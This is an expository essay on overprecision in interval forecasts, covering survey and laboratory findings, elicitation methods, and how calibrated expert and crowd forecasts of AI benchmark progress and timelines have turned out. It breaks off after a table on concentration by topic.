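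Experts also did badly early in the COVID-19 pandemic. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* reports an April 2020 survey in which 140 British experts and about 2,000 members of the public predicted four quantities, such as deaths, for the end of that year. The experts' 75% intervals contained an average of 1.8 of the four outcomes, and the public did worse. Here too the outcomes shared a cause, because a worse pandemic than expected raised both deaths and infections.

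The executives' intervals contained the true value 36% of the time. If errors are normal and centred on zero, those intervals extended only about 0.47 standard deviations to each side, instead of the 1.28 needed for 80% coverage, so they needed to be roughly 2.7 times as wide.

| Study | Forecasters and questions | Stated level | Observed coverage | Widening needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
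| Alpert and Raiffa | Students, general quantities | 50% | About 33% | 1.6 times |
| Alpert and Raiffa | Students, general quantities | 98% | About 60% | 2.8 times |
| McKenzie and colleagues | Typical result in earlier research | 90% | About 50% | 2.4 times |
| Soll and Klayman | General knowledge, single range | 80% | 39% | 2.5 times |
| Ben-David and colleagues | Financial executives, share returns | 80% | 36% | 2.7 times |
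| COVID-19 survey | British experts, pandemic outcomes | 75% | 45% | 1.9 times |

The two rows for Alpert and Raiffa show that a single multiplier can't correct a forecast. Their students' outer limits had to be widened much more than their quartiles, so a better forecast would have had fatter tails as well as a wider middle.

Knowing more about a subject doesn't necessarily make people's ranges contain the answer more often. McKenzie and colleagues asked information technology professionals and students at the University of California, San Diego about both the technology industry and the university, so that each group was expert on one topic. The experts' intervals were centred closer to the truth, which made them more likely to contain the answer, but they were also narrower, which made them less likely to, and the two effects cancelled out. The experts' forecasts were still more useful,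 because their narrower intervals contained the answer just as often. But this result gives no reason to expect an AI researcher's 80% interval to be more likely to contain the answer than anyone else's.

### Why ranges come out too narrow

One explanation is that people remember too few cases. *The Naïve Intuitive Statistician* (Juslin, Winman and Hansson, 2007) proposes that people make an estimate by recalling a handful of similar cases and treating their spread as the spread of the whole population. Suppose someone recalls four random cases and gives the range from the lowest to the highest. A new case is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to fifth among the five, and it falls inside the range if it ranks second, third or fourth. So the range will contain the new case 60% of the time.

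A second explanation is anchoring. People may start from their best guess and move too little in each direction. If so, asking them to state a best guess first should strengthen the anchor and make them more overconfident. Block and Harper tested this and found no such increase. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy (2020)* compared people who gave a best guess before their interval with people who gave it afterward, and the order made no difference to calibration. These results count against the simple version of anchoring, though people may form a best guess even when no one asks for it.

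Yaniv and Foster proposed that people give narrow ranges because they want to be informative. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), they asked people to compare two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, 140 to 150 and 50 to 300. The correct number was 159, so only the wide range contained it, but most people preferred the narrow one.

That preference is more reasonable than it sounds. If both were 80% intervals, the interval score would give the narrow range a loss of 10 + 10 × 9 = 100 and the wide one a loss of 250. At 90%, each unit of miss adds 20, so the narrow range's loss would be 190, still lower than the wide one's. At 95%, each unit adds 40, and the narrow range's loss would be 370, higher than the wide one's. Someone who answers as if talking to a friend may balance precision and error sensibly, but not in the way the stated percentage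 requires.

The memory account and the informativeness account both predict that people will do better when they only have to judge the probability of an interval someone else supplies. On the memory account, this is because the share of recalled cases inside a given interval is right on average, even in a small sample. On the informativeness account, it is because people don't need to make an interval they are given more useful. Better performance on this task therefore doesn't favor either account. Hansson, Juslin and Winman found more specific support for the memory account in 2008. People with less short-term memory capacity gave more overconfident intervals, and extensive practice with a task barely helped. The memory account also fits the finding that experts don't get better coverage, because expertise adds to what a person knows but not to how many cases they can hold in mind at once.

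*Overconfidence in probability distributions*, by Soll, Palley and colleagues, separates the variation among real outcomes from people's imperfect knowledge of that variation. Someone guessing the temperature on a random day in an unfamiliar city has to allow both for differences between days and for being wrong about the city's climate. Participants' distributions were about as spread out as the real outcomes, but they didn't add enough for their uncertainty about the true distribution, even though they knew they were uncertain. In terms of the formula for the best width, they included the variance of outcomes but mostly left out the expected squared error in their centre.

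These explanations can all be partly right. The informativeness account fits quick answers in conversation, but it is a weaker explanation for the overconfidence of the economists in the Philadelphia survey, who had to fill in a whole distribution.

### How the question changes the width

Each way of asking for someone's uncertainty should recover the same beliefs. In practice, the choice can change coverage by dozens of percentage points.

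The largest difference in overconfidence is between producing an interval and judging one. *Subjective Probability Intervals* (Winman, Hansson and Juslin, 2004) reports two experiments in which overconfidence almost vanished when participants judged the probability that given intervals contained the quantity. The paper uses this result to design a procedure in which a computer shows someone an interval and asks how likely it is to contain the answer. If the goal is an 80% interval, the computer narrows the interval when the person answers above 80% and widens it when they answer below, until they answer 80%. But *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (Haran, Moore and Morewedge, 2010) reports that people went back to intervals that were too narrow when they later answered in another format.

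Asking for each bound separately is simpler. The researcher asks for a value that the answer has a 90% chance of exceeding, then for one that it has a 90% chance of falling below, which together form an 80% interval. In Soll and Klayman's comparison, this raised the share of ranges containing the answer from 39% to 57%. They attributed this to people searching their knowledge twice and finding more varied evidence. But the method doesn't reliably help. In an experiment by Haran and colleagues, separate bounds and a single 90% range both contained the answer 73.8% of the time. The financial executives also gave separate low and high values, and their ranges contained the answer only 36% of the time.

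Speirs-Bridge and colleagues added a step to this approach. Their experts gave a realistic lower limit, a realistic upper limit and a best guess, then said how confident they were that the truth lay between the limits. Researchers can rescale the range to any confidence level. If someone is 60% sure of a range and we assume a normal distribution, the matching 80% interval is about 1.5 times as wide. Across three studies of epidemiologists, ecologists and other specialists, the 80% intervals contained the truth 68.1% of the time on average, according to the blog post *How To Survey Confidence*. That is still too low, but much closer to 80% than most results for single ranges.

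Better elicitation doesn't always lead to better forecasts. In *Interval Elicitation of Forecasts in a Prediction Market*, Olson, Twardy and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned some traders to give a low, a high and a best estimate of an event's probability before they could see or change the market's estimate. Their later trades were slightly more accurate than those of other traders, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The extra work also seems to have discouraged people from trading, as only 80 of the 1,275 people in that group ever changed a market estimate, compared with 145 of 1,276 in the other.

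### Spreading probability over every possible date

Haran and colleagues proposed a method called SPIES, for Subjective Probability Interval Estimates. It divides all the possible answers into bins, and the forecaster assigns a probability to each. In one of their experiments, participants estimated when each American president of the twentieth century was first elected, with one bin per decade.

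Suppose the question is when Herbert Hoover was first elected. The method works like this.

1. The forecaster sees ten bins, from 1900–1909 to 1990–1999.
2. She gives each a probability, and the ten must add up to 100%. Say she gives 2% to the 1900s, 8% to the 1910s, 35% to the 1920s, 30% to the 1930s, 15% to the 1940s, 5% to the 1950s, 3% to the 1960s, 1% each to the 1970s and 1980s, and nothing to the 1990s.
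3. To find a 90% interval, the researcher starts with her most likely decade, the 1920s, and adds neighbouring decades in order of probability. The 1930s bring the total to 65%, the 1940s to 80% and the 1910s to 88%.
4. The likeliest remaining neighbour is the 1950s, with 5%. The researcher needs only 2% more, so takes two-fifths of that decade, or four years.

Her 90% interval is therefore 1910 to 1953, which contains the right answer, 1928. The same answers also give an 80% interval of 1920 to 1949. For a lopsided distribution such as an AI timeline, reading off the quantiles is better. Her 5% and 95% quantiles fall in late 1913 and at the end of 1959, so an interval between them extends later than the one in step 4.

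SPIES gave better coverage than ordinary 90% intervals in all three experiments.

| Question | Participants | Coverage of ordinary 90% intervals | Coverage of 90% SPIES intervals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature in Pittsburgh a month ahead | 103 | 73.8% | 88.3% |
| Temperature in Washington, DC, a month ahead | 116 | 29.2% | 73.9% |
| First election of 16 presidents | 334 | 54.3% | 76.9% |

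The presidential experiment is the most informative because it had 16 different answers. In the temperature experiments, everyone was predicting nearly the same weather, so one cold week could affect most of the results. On the presidential questions, SPIES raised the hit rate almost entirely by widening the intervals. SPIES intervals averaged 36.3 years, compared with 18.2 for ordinary ones, and their centres were no closer to the truth. Even at twice the width, their hit rate was 13 points short of 90%.

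The choice of bins also affects people's forecasts. In the Washington experiment, some participants saw ten main bins and others saw twenty. Those with twenty gave some probability to 6.4 bins on average, compared with 4.2 for those with ten, but their bins were finer, so their intervals were still narrower. An AI survey with two-year bins might therefore produce narrower timelines than one with ten-year bins, even if the respondents had the same beliefs. Because AGI has no natural last date, the survey also needs an open bin such as "after 2100 or never", which may prompt people to give that outcome some probability.

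Hu and Simmons (2022) challenge SPIES because of that prompt. In *Does Constructing A Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, they argue that people may put probability in a bin because the form shows it to them, without thinking the outcome possible. People's intervals would then widen while their confidence stayed the same. To test this, Hu and Simmons ran ten preregistered experiments in which everyone made a best guess about a football game or other people's preferences, and only some then filled in a distribution. They then measured everyone's confidence in the best guess in the same way. Filling in the distribution sometimes had no effect on confidence but usually raised it, apparently because it reinforced what people already believed.

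Hu and Simmons expected the opposite. They also couldn't replicate one of the original findings, that people give wider ordinary intervals after practising with SPIES. Their result suggests that a forecaster can draw a wide curve and become more confident in the date in the middle. It doesn't invalidate the better coverage in the table, which the original team measured against true answers.

### Is overprecision an artefact of the question?

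The LessWrong post *The case for overconfidence is overstated* argues that if a change of wording can nearly remove overconfidence, perhaps people were never very overconfident. A 90% interval should match the forecaster's probability judgments. When it doesn't, a bad interval may show only that people are bad at producing intervals. In the comments, one participant grants that probability judgments can be wrong too. People sometimes look overconfident in claims they think more than 50% likely and underconfident in claims they think less likely.

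There is good evidence for this objection. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore and Swift (2017) studied thousands of people who gave probabilities for hundreds of political events over three years. The forecasters were overconfident by only 3 percentage points on average, and by 1 point when they had training and worked in teams. Even Moore and Schatz, who regard overprecision as a real and common bias, acknowledge in *The three faces of overconfidence* that ordinary people rarely deal with confidence intervals, so unfamiliarity may contribute to their errors.

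Intervals also seem to be a poor measure of how sure someone feels. People who turn out to be wrong should be more surprised if they were very confident than if they had doubts. Moore and Schatz (2020), in *Overprecision increases subsequent surprise*, found this pattern with some measures of confidence, but not with confidence intervals. Hu and Simmons let football fans bet on whether their predictions were within five points of the final score. The decision to bet correlated modestly with confidence ratings and stated probabilities, at about 0.28, but almost not at all with the width of people's 90% intervals.

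Rounding may add to the problem. *Uncertainty measures from partially rounded probabilistic forecast surveys* (Glas and Hartmann, 2022) linked the mismatch between professional forecasters' stated variances and their errors to how the forecasters round probabilities. An economist who thinks a recession has a 3% chance but rounds to the nearest 10% may write zero, and a few such entries will cut off both tails of her forecast.

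But overprecision also appears in people's behavior when they aren't asked for intervals. Albert Mannes and Don Moore had participants make estimates in a task where errors in one direction could be penalized more than errors in the other. Someone who is unsure should shift her estimate toward the less penalized error, and shift it further the less sure she is. If guessing too low is penalized three times as much per unit as guessing too high, she should report her 75% quantile. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Are Overly Confident in Their Own Knowledge, Despite Errors*, Mannes and Moore concluded that excessive certainty drives some overprecision. The economists' record supports this too, since their survey asks for probabilities of given ranges.

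So the wording probably accounts for much of the most extreme overprecision, but not all of it. The cause also matters less to someone reading a timeline than to a psychologist studying the forecaster. If a ministry plans around 80% intervals that contain the answer only 40% of the time, the outcome will fall outside the interval six times in ten, whether its adviser was too sure or just bad at giving intervals.

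The best way to correct a range that is too narrow depends on how it was produced. If an adviser gave her range off the top of her head, asking her for the probabilities of particular dates may fix most of the problem. Making her range 2.5 times as wide would be cruder, and if she had already worked out her timeline year by year, it could easily make the range too wide.

### The same question asked by year and by probability

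AI Impacts is a research group that surveys machine-learning researchers. Its 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents, is the source of the AI researchers' 2047 median. In its surveys, the group tested the effect of wording by randomly giving each respondent one of two versions of the question. In the fixed-probability version, researchers gave the number of years until the chance of arrival reached 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-year version, they gave the chance of arrival within set numbers of years.

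In AI Impacts' surveys, people asked for the chance of AI arriving within a fixed number of years tended to put arrival later than people asked when the chance would reach a fixed level. Anyone with a settled timeline should give matching answers to both questions. A researcher who says the chance reaches 50% in 20 years should also say that the chance within 20 years is 50%. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so differences in who answered can't easily explain the gap.

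AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves from both versions, so its headline date falls between the dates the two versions would give separately. Suppose the fixed-probability group gives a 50% chance of arrival within 20 years and the fixed-year group gives 30%. If the groups are the same size, the combined forecast is 40%, so its median is later than the first group's median of 20 years.

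How much the wording of the question affects the width depends on how wide the timelines already are. Suppose two wordings give medians of 20 and 35 years. On the log scale, half the distance between the medians is about 0.28. If each timeline has a log-scale standard deviation of 0.9, as a very wide one might, averaging the two raises it to √(0.81 + 0.08), or about 0.94, an increase of only 5%. If each has a standard deviation of 0.3, averaging raises it to about 0.41, an increase of 37%. The wording moves the median by 15 years in both cases, but in this example it widens the timeline much only when people claim to know the date fairly precisely.

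This is a reason to check how forecasters produced their timelines before comparing them. LEAP, for example, publishes dates for fixed probabilities. If the AI Impacts pattern holds there too, asking the same experts for their probabilities by 2040 or 2060 might have produced later dates.

Forecasters can run a small version of this test on themselves. Suppose a forecaster writes down 2029 as her 10% quantile and 2070 as her 90% quantile. A few weeks later, without looking at those answers, she estimates the chance of arrival by the end of 2029 and by the end of 2070. If she now gives 20% and 70%, her original 80% interval contains only half of her probability, and she has to decide which set of answers she believes.

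## How have ranges held up in forecasts of AI progress?

In *You should forecast the future of AI*, the machine-learning researcher Nicholas Carlini (2024) asked readers of his website roughly 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. They were to answer half with a probability and the rest with a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer. One question was what percentage of the other contestants the best AI would have beaten in a major programming contest. A range of 0 to 100% was certain to contain the answer, but *AI forecasting retrospective* (Carlini, 2025) reports that no possible answer fell within more than half of the readers' ranges.

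We can tell that such ranges are too narrow without knowing the answer. If two people answer many questions and their 90% ranges never overlap, at most one of them can be right on each question. Their hit rates can then add up to at most 100%, when they should add up to 180%. In Carlini's survey, no value lay inside more than half of the ranges, so the group's hit rate on that question can't exceed 50%.

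A calibrated group could still have bad luck on one question. But if only 10% of its ranges miss on average, at most one question in five can be missed by half or more of them. Carlini reports that the overconfidence was consistent across all the questions, so bad luck is a poor explanation.

This test shows only that the readers' ranges were too narrow for people who disagreed so much. It doesn't show whose centres were wrong, because some readers expected rapid progress, others expected little, and either group may turn out to be right. We need questions with known answers to find out where the centres should have been.

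### Results that beat the forecasts

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the 172 questions that now have answers. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to what AI achieved.

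| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH (school competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these are the chances of progress at least this fast, both groups' medians were too low on all four questions, because every chance is below 50%. An 80% interval leaves 10% of the probability above it, so the superforecasters' 80% intervals would have missed three of the four results, while the experts' would have missed only the olympiad result. The superforecasters' 90% intervals would have missed only the olympiad result, and the experts' would have missed none. The experts' distributions were therefore wide enough to allow for most of what happened, even though they were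 centred too low.

The same people weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Their median forecasts were too high for how much carbon dioxide machines would capture directly from the air in 2024. Superforecasters predicted 0.32 million tonnes and experts predicted 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

LEAP's newer forecasts of AI have also tended to be too low. In late 2025, its median expert expected the best AI to score 14% in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 33% forecast for 2030 soon after the survey closed. However, a reader pointed out in a comment on the post that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and a score of 14%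 would have meant solving about two. On a test this short, luck alone gives a score near 33% a standard error of about 12 percentage points. A forecast of such a score needs a range wide enough to allow for that luck, even if the forecaster knows exactly how good the models will be.

In April and May 2026, LEAP asked for forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI can complete 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours, and the median member of the public 3 hours. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that this was already close to the experts' figure, with more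 than seven months left in the year.

METR's measurements are also noisy. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster's post from March 2026, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for METR's estimate of how long a task Claude Opus 4.6 could handle. The interval is wide partly because the test contains few very long tasks. A forecast of METR's next published number has to allow for this measurement error as well as for uncertainty about AI progress.

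Both LEAP results arrived before their deadlines, and early reports like these will contain too many underestimates. If a model beats a forecast for the end of 2026 in May, we know then that the forecast was too low, but we can't know that a forecast was too high until the year is over. These reports also compare results with the median forecast, so they give very little evidence about the spread.

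The same applies to most reviews of who predicted AI progress well. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that AI experts did better, and that the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Developments those leaders expected within 6 months generally took 6 to 18 months.

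Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR estimated a speedup of about 2 times for Anthropic, with a confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 3. Greenblatt's range ends about where METR's begins, though he and METR may define the speedup differently.

### The forecasts of 2021

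Some older forecasts come with full distributions. In August 2021, the Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt and his research group set up a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind to predict AI's best scores on four benchmarks. The best score on MATH was then 6.9%. Forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, found that both results fell in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions. The score on a video benchmark was somewhat above the forecast, and the score on a test of whether image classifiers can withstand deliberate tampering was somewhat below.

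Hypermind was partly to blame because it limited how wide a distribution people could enter. Eli Lifland, a participant, thought there was a 40% chance that the limit had caused his MMLU miss, but he was 90% sure that the MATH result would have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety to predict MATH scores for 2026, with no limit on width. They put only about a quarter of their probability above 50.3%, a score that AI reached four years early.

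The MATH forecast was both too low and too narrow. Forecasters could have kept 12.7% as their median and still given a range wide enough to include 50%. A commenter on Steinhardt's post pointed to a precedent in LAMBADA, a language benchmark on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its introduction. Scores can jump like this because a single new system may set the record. The 50.3% result on MATH came out on the day the forecast was due.

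A year later, some forecasters had adjusted well. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reports that the 2023 results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th percentile for MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus did about as well. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* gives quartiles of 70.7% and 79.5%, slightly above the result of 69.6%. Hypermind's narrower distributions contained the MATH result but again missed the MMLU result badly.

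Steinhardt also compared two forecasts with nearly the same median but different spreads. For the 2024 score on MATH, his median was 80.7% and the median of the tournament's AI experts was 80%, but his 95% quantile was 97.5% and theirs was 95%. Each forecast implied a 5% chance that the score would exceed its 95% quantile. The Metaculus crowd later put that chance at about 15% for the experts' quantile and 7% for his. He credits his better quantile mainly to practice at calibration.

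The 2021 forecasters expected a MATH score of just over 50% in 2025. Barnett's Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021) resolved at 94.8% on January 1, 2025.

In 2023, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy published an analysis of 69 resolved questions from a tournament on AI progress that it had commissioned from Metaculus. A statistical test across all the questions found no clear sign of miscalibration. But the forecasts were too low for benchmarks, and too high for computing power and the number of research papers.

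Opposite errors can cancel in pooled data. If three-quarters of benchmark results land above the median forecast and three-quarters of an equal number of other results land below it, the whole set looks unbiased. The analysis also found that when forecasts were overoptimistic, with results below the median, more than half of those results fell below the 10% quantile, when only one in five should have. The forecasts may have been too narrow, or their centres may have been much too high.

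Forecasts in an earlier Metaculus tournament, with 34 resolved questions, showed no bias and weak signs of underconfidence on yes-or-no questions. Metaculus found in its own analysis that its AI forecasts clearly beat simple baselines, although critics had described some of them as near chance.

### Ranges that held up

In the 2025 AI Digest survey, 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. Epoch AI published the results, including how often participants' 80% intervals contained the actual outcome.

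| Question | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals containing the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
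| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the top US problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

Across the seven questions, these percentages imply that 702 of 906 intervals, or 77%, contained the result. That is close to the target and almost twice the 39% in Soll and Klayman's general-knowledge study.

On the revenue question, the median forecast was barely half the actual figure, but 58% of the intervals still contained it, which is why it matters to separate centre from spread. The survey gave participants an outdated starting point, putting the companies' combined revenue rate at $4.7 billion when it was about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. That explains only part of the error, because many participants expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

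The 77% may not hold for other forecasters or in other years. Intervals were optional, and only 35–40% of the people who answered each question gave a valid one. Those who did may have been unusually careful, or had better medians than everyone else. Participants mostly came from AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. In a year of fast progress, that outlook may have put the centres of their ranges closer to the results than other people's. The same ranges might have done worse in a slow year.

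Forecasts of fast progress can also be wrong. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best result was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. If Naam is right that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks, forecasts of its practical abilities may be too high even when forecasts of its benchmark scores are too low.

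A 2016 survey of 352 AI researchers at first seemed to have an even better record. It asked when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school history essay. Alexander graded the answers in *Through a Glass Darkly* in 2023 and found six median dates too early and six too late. Only one of the researchers' ranges failed, because AI still hadn't beaten the best human players of the video game Angry Birds.

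Alexander calls these 90% ranges, but they seem to run from the date by which researchers saw a 10% chance of reaching a milestone to the date by which they saw a 90% chance, which would make them 80% ranges. It was also too early for many of them to have failed. If AI hasn't reached a milestone yet, its range has failed only if the late end has passed, and some of the median dates were decades away.

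The survey's 2022 repeat gives more serious reason to doubt the ranges. Nine milestones arrived before its median dates, eight of them before the early end of the range. Some had already happened when the researchers answered. For example, they expected AI to play poker well enough to win the World Series by 2027, but the judges counted a 2019 system as having done it. ChatGPT met five other milestones about three months after the survey, though the researchers had expected them to take between four and ten years.

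Alexander suspects that researchers partly choose a number of years that sounds right for a hard problem, and give much the same number whenever they are asked. Over the six years between surveys, the median date for a typical milestone moved three years later. Someone who always says "six years" will look accurate if asked six years before the event, but badly wrong if asked three months before it. The 2016 survey's good record may therefore be partly due to when it was taken.

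### Many misses with one cause

Five of the 2022 survey's misses came from a single product. Epoch AI notes that scores on the AI Digest survey's five benchmarks are correlated, perhaps because they all reflect the same general capability.

This makes a long list of questions less informative than it looks. If n errors are equally variable and every pair has correlation ρ, their average is as uncertain as the average of

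n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent errors. Twenty questions with a correlation of 0.3 are then worth about three independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth about two. Adding questions doesn't help much either, because at a correlation of 0.3 even a thousand are worth fewer than four.

Suppose someone's 80% intervals contain 12 of 20 results. If the hits are independent, a 60% hit rate is more than two standard deviations below 80%, which is fairly strong evidence of overprecision. If the hits have a correlation of 0.3, the same rate is less than one standard deviation below 80%, and a well-calibrated forecaster could easily do as badly.

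If the four AI results in the persuasion tournament had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four. If a single cause drove them, so that any progress fast enough for the olympiad gold also produced the other three, the chance would be the 2.3% they gave the olympiad gold, or about 1 in 43. The true chance is probably in between, which still reflects poorly on the superforecasters, but much less so than four independent failures would.

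A varied set of questions gives better evidence. In the Metaculus tournament, forecasters erred in one direction on benchmarks and in the opposite direction on computing power and papers, a difference that a test with only benchmarks would have missed. Asking again in later years also helps, since each year brings some new surprises. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) proposes frequent tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away, with separate calibration records for machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets.

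### From next year's scores to AGI

A forecaster whose benchmark predictions keep coming in too low should raise her central estimates before widening her ranges, since widening in both directions would also add probability to slow progress. It is less clear how she should change her AGI timeline. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 forecast AI research benchmarks about as well as people who expected it later. In the persuasion tournament, accuracy on short-run questions likewise had almost no correlation with views about long-run risks. One reason may be that people can agree about next year's scores and disagree about what those scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who expects AGI to take decades. It says a crucial difference between his timeline and Lifland's is how well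 benchmarks track progress toward AGI.

The size of the errors is just as hard to extrapolate. Open Philanthropy found no clear difference in accuracy between questions less than a year away and those about two years away, but that is little evidence about forecasts for 2050. The revenue forecast, for example, was too low by a factor of 1.9 after one year. If a forecaster typically makes errors of that size each year, and they are independent, her typical error after ten years is a factor of about 7.6. If she underestimates growth by that factor every year, her error after ten years is a factor of about 600. She can't tell from one year's result which of these to expect.

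Fast results are a reason to doubt timelines that leave almost no probability on the next few years, but they don't test the probability given to later dates. One tournament question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts' forecast by a factor of nine, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters' by a factor of only 1.09.

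## Do forecasters who doubt their own accuracy do better with wider distributions?

Someone who doubts their own accuracy may decide to widen their AI timeline. Whether this helps depends on three questions, each with its own evidence:

- Do people who give wider forecasts score better than people who give narrower ones?
- Does the same person give wider forecasts on the questions where their errors are larger?
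- Does a forecast's score improve when someone widens it, whether because of training, feedback or a formula?

These questions can have different answers. Suppose an expert's errors have a standard deviation of 5 years and a novice's have a standard deviation of 10, and both state exactly the right width. The novice's forecasts are twice as wide and score worse by ln 2, or about 0.69 nats per question. But if he copied the expert's width, he would lose another 0.81 nats per question. Comparing the two forecasters therefore makes width look harmful, even though a narrower distribution would worsen the novice's score.

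On the whole, the evidence better supports widening forecasts by a formula based on past errors than widening them because the forecaster feels unsure. Forecasters who feel unsure often don't widen their forecasts, and when forecasts do get wider, the extra width can be in the wrong part of the distribution.

### Do people with wider forecasts score better?

*Probability Aggregation in Time-Series* (Satopää, Jensen and colleagues, 2014) analysed a political forecasting tournament with more than 2,300 participants and 166 questions. Participants gave the probability of each event and rated their own expertise from 1 to 5. The questions were yes-or-no, so the counterpart of a wide distribution is a probability near 50%.

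They compared each expertise group with a pooled forecast that they had calibrated against the outcomes. For each group, they estimated how much to multiply the pooled forecast's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), to get the group's typical forecast. A group with a factor of 0.6 would typically give about 70% when the pooled forecast was 80%. All five groups had factors below 1, so all were too cautious by this standard, though people who claimed more expertise were less overcautious.

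Forecasters who doubted themselves therefore made more cautious forecasts, which makes sense if they really knew less. Someone who knows nothing about a question should say 50%, and someone who knows a little should stay close to that. But the two groups with the lowest self-ratings were hard to tell apart. Satopää and colleagues take this as a sign that people are poor at judging how little they know about an unfamiliar subject. Those two groups made up 56% of all the ratings, so most ratings fell in the range where they distinguished forecasters least well.

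The result doesn't show that cautious people score better, or that the participants were individually underconfident. If ten people each hold a different piece of evidence for an event, each may be right to say 65%, even though all ten pieces together would justify 90%.

Surveys of economists allow a more direct comparison because respondents give whole distributions. *Forecast Uncertainty—Ex Ante and Ex Post* (Clements, 2014) compared the uncertainty that individual economists stated in the Philadelphia Fed's survey with the accuracy of their forecasts, and found little evidence of a link. One reason may be that stated uncertainty is partly a habit. *A Closer Look at the Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement* (Rich and Tracy, 2021) studied a similar survey by the European Central Bank and found that some economists persistently stated more uncertainty than others.

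If most economists are overprecise and about equally well informed, those who usually give wider distributions should score better. The European survey partly supports this, since many of its participants could have scored better by increasing variances that were too small. The shape of a forecast seems to matter less than its width. Kenny, Kostka and Masera (2011) found that neither the skew of an economist's distribution nor the amount of probability in its tails contributed significantly to a better score. In the students' answers to general-knowledge questions, however, the outer limits needed the most widening, so this result may not carry over to quantities with long tails, such as the arrival date of AGI.

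### Do people widen where their errors are larger?

This is hard to check with only one error per question. If a forecaster judged her own accuracy perfectly, her errors might have a standard deviation of 1 year on half of her questions and 2 years on the other half, and she would always state the correct standard deviation. The correlation between her stated width and the size of her error would still be only about 0.39, because even a question with a large typical error often produces a small one. A weak correlation like Clements's therefore doesn't prove that the economists' widths were uninformative.

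Comparing groups of questions gets around this problem. Like the New York Fed's researchers, Clements found that economists' distributions were too narrow mainly in forecasts for a year or more ahead, while at short range they were too wide. The survey asks about fixed calendar years, so each forecast gets easier as the year goes on. The economists narrowed their distributions, but not enough to match their smaller errors. Widening every distribution by the same factor would have improved their long-range forecasts and made their short-range ones worse.

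Soll and colleagues tested the same thing in the laboratory by varying how much people knew. In one experiment, 594 people assigned probabilities to ranges of values for quantities such as the commuting time of a random worker in a given American city. The researchers measured how concentrated each distribution was, from 0 for equal probability in every range to 1 for all of it in a single range. They also calculated how concentrated each distribution should have been, given what the person knew.

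Telling some participants the true median for the city made their forecasts more accurate, and the justified concentration rose from 0.21 to 0.27. People who weren't told the median should have spread their probability more widely, but their average concentration was 0.44, compared with 0.43 for those who were told.

People did vary their widths from topic to topic. The table shows the averages for participants who didn't get the median.

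| Topic | Concentration people gave | Concentration their knowledge justified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commuting time | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Education | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Household income | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Home prices | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Daily high temperature | 0.51 | 0.38 |

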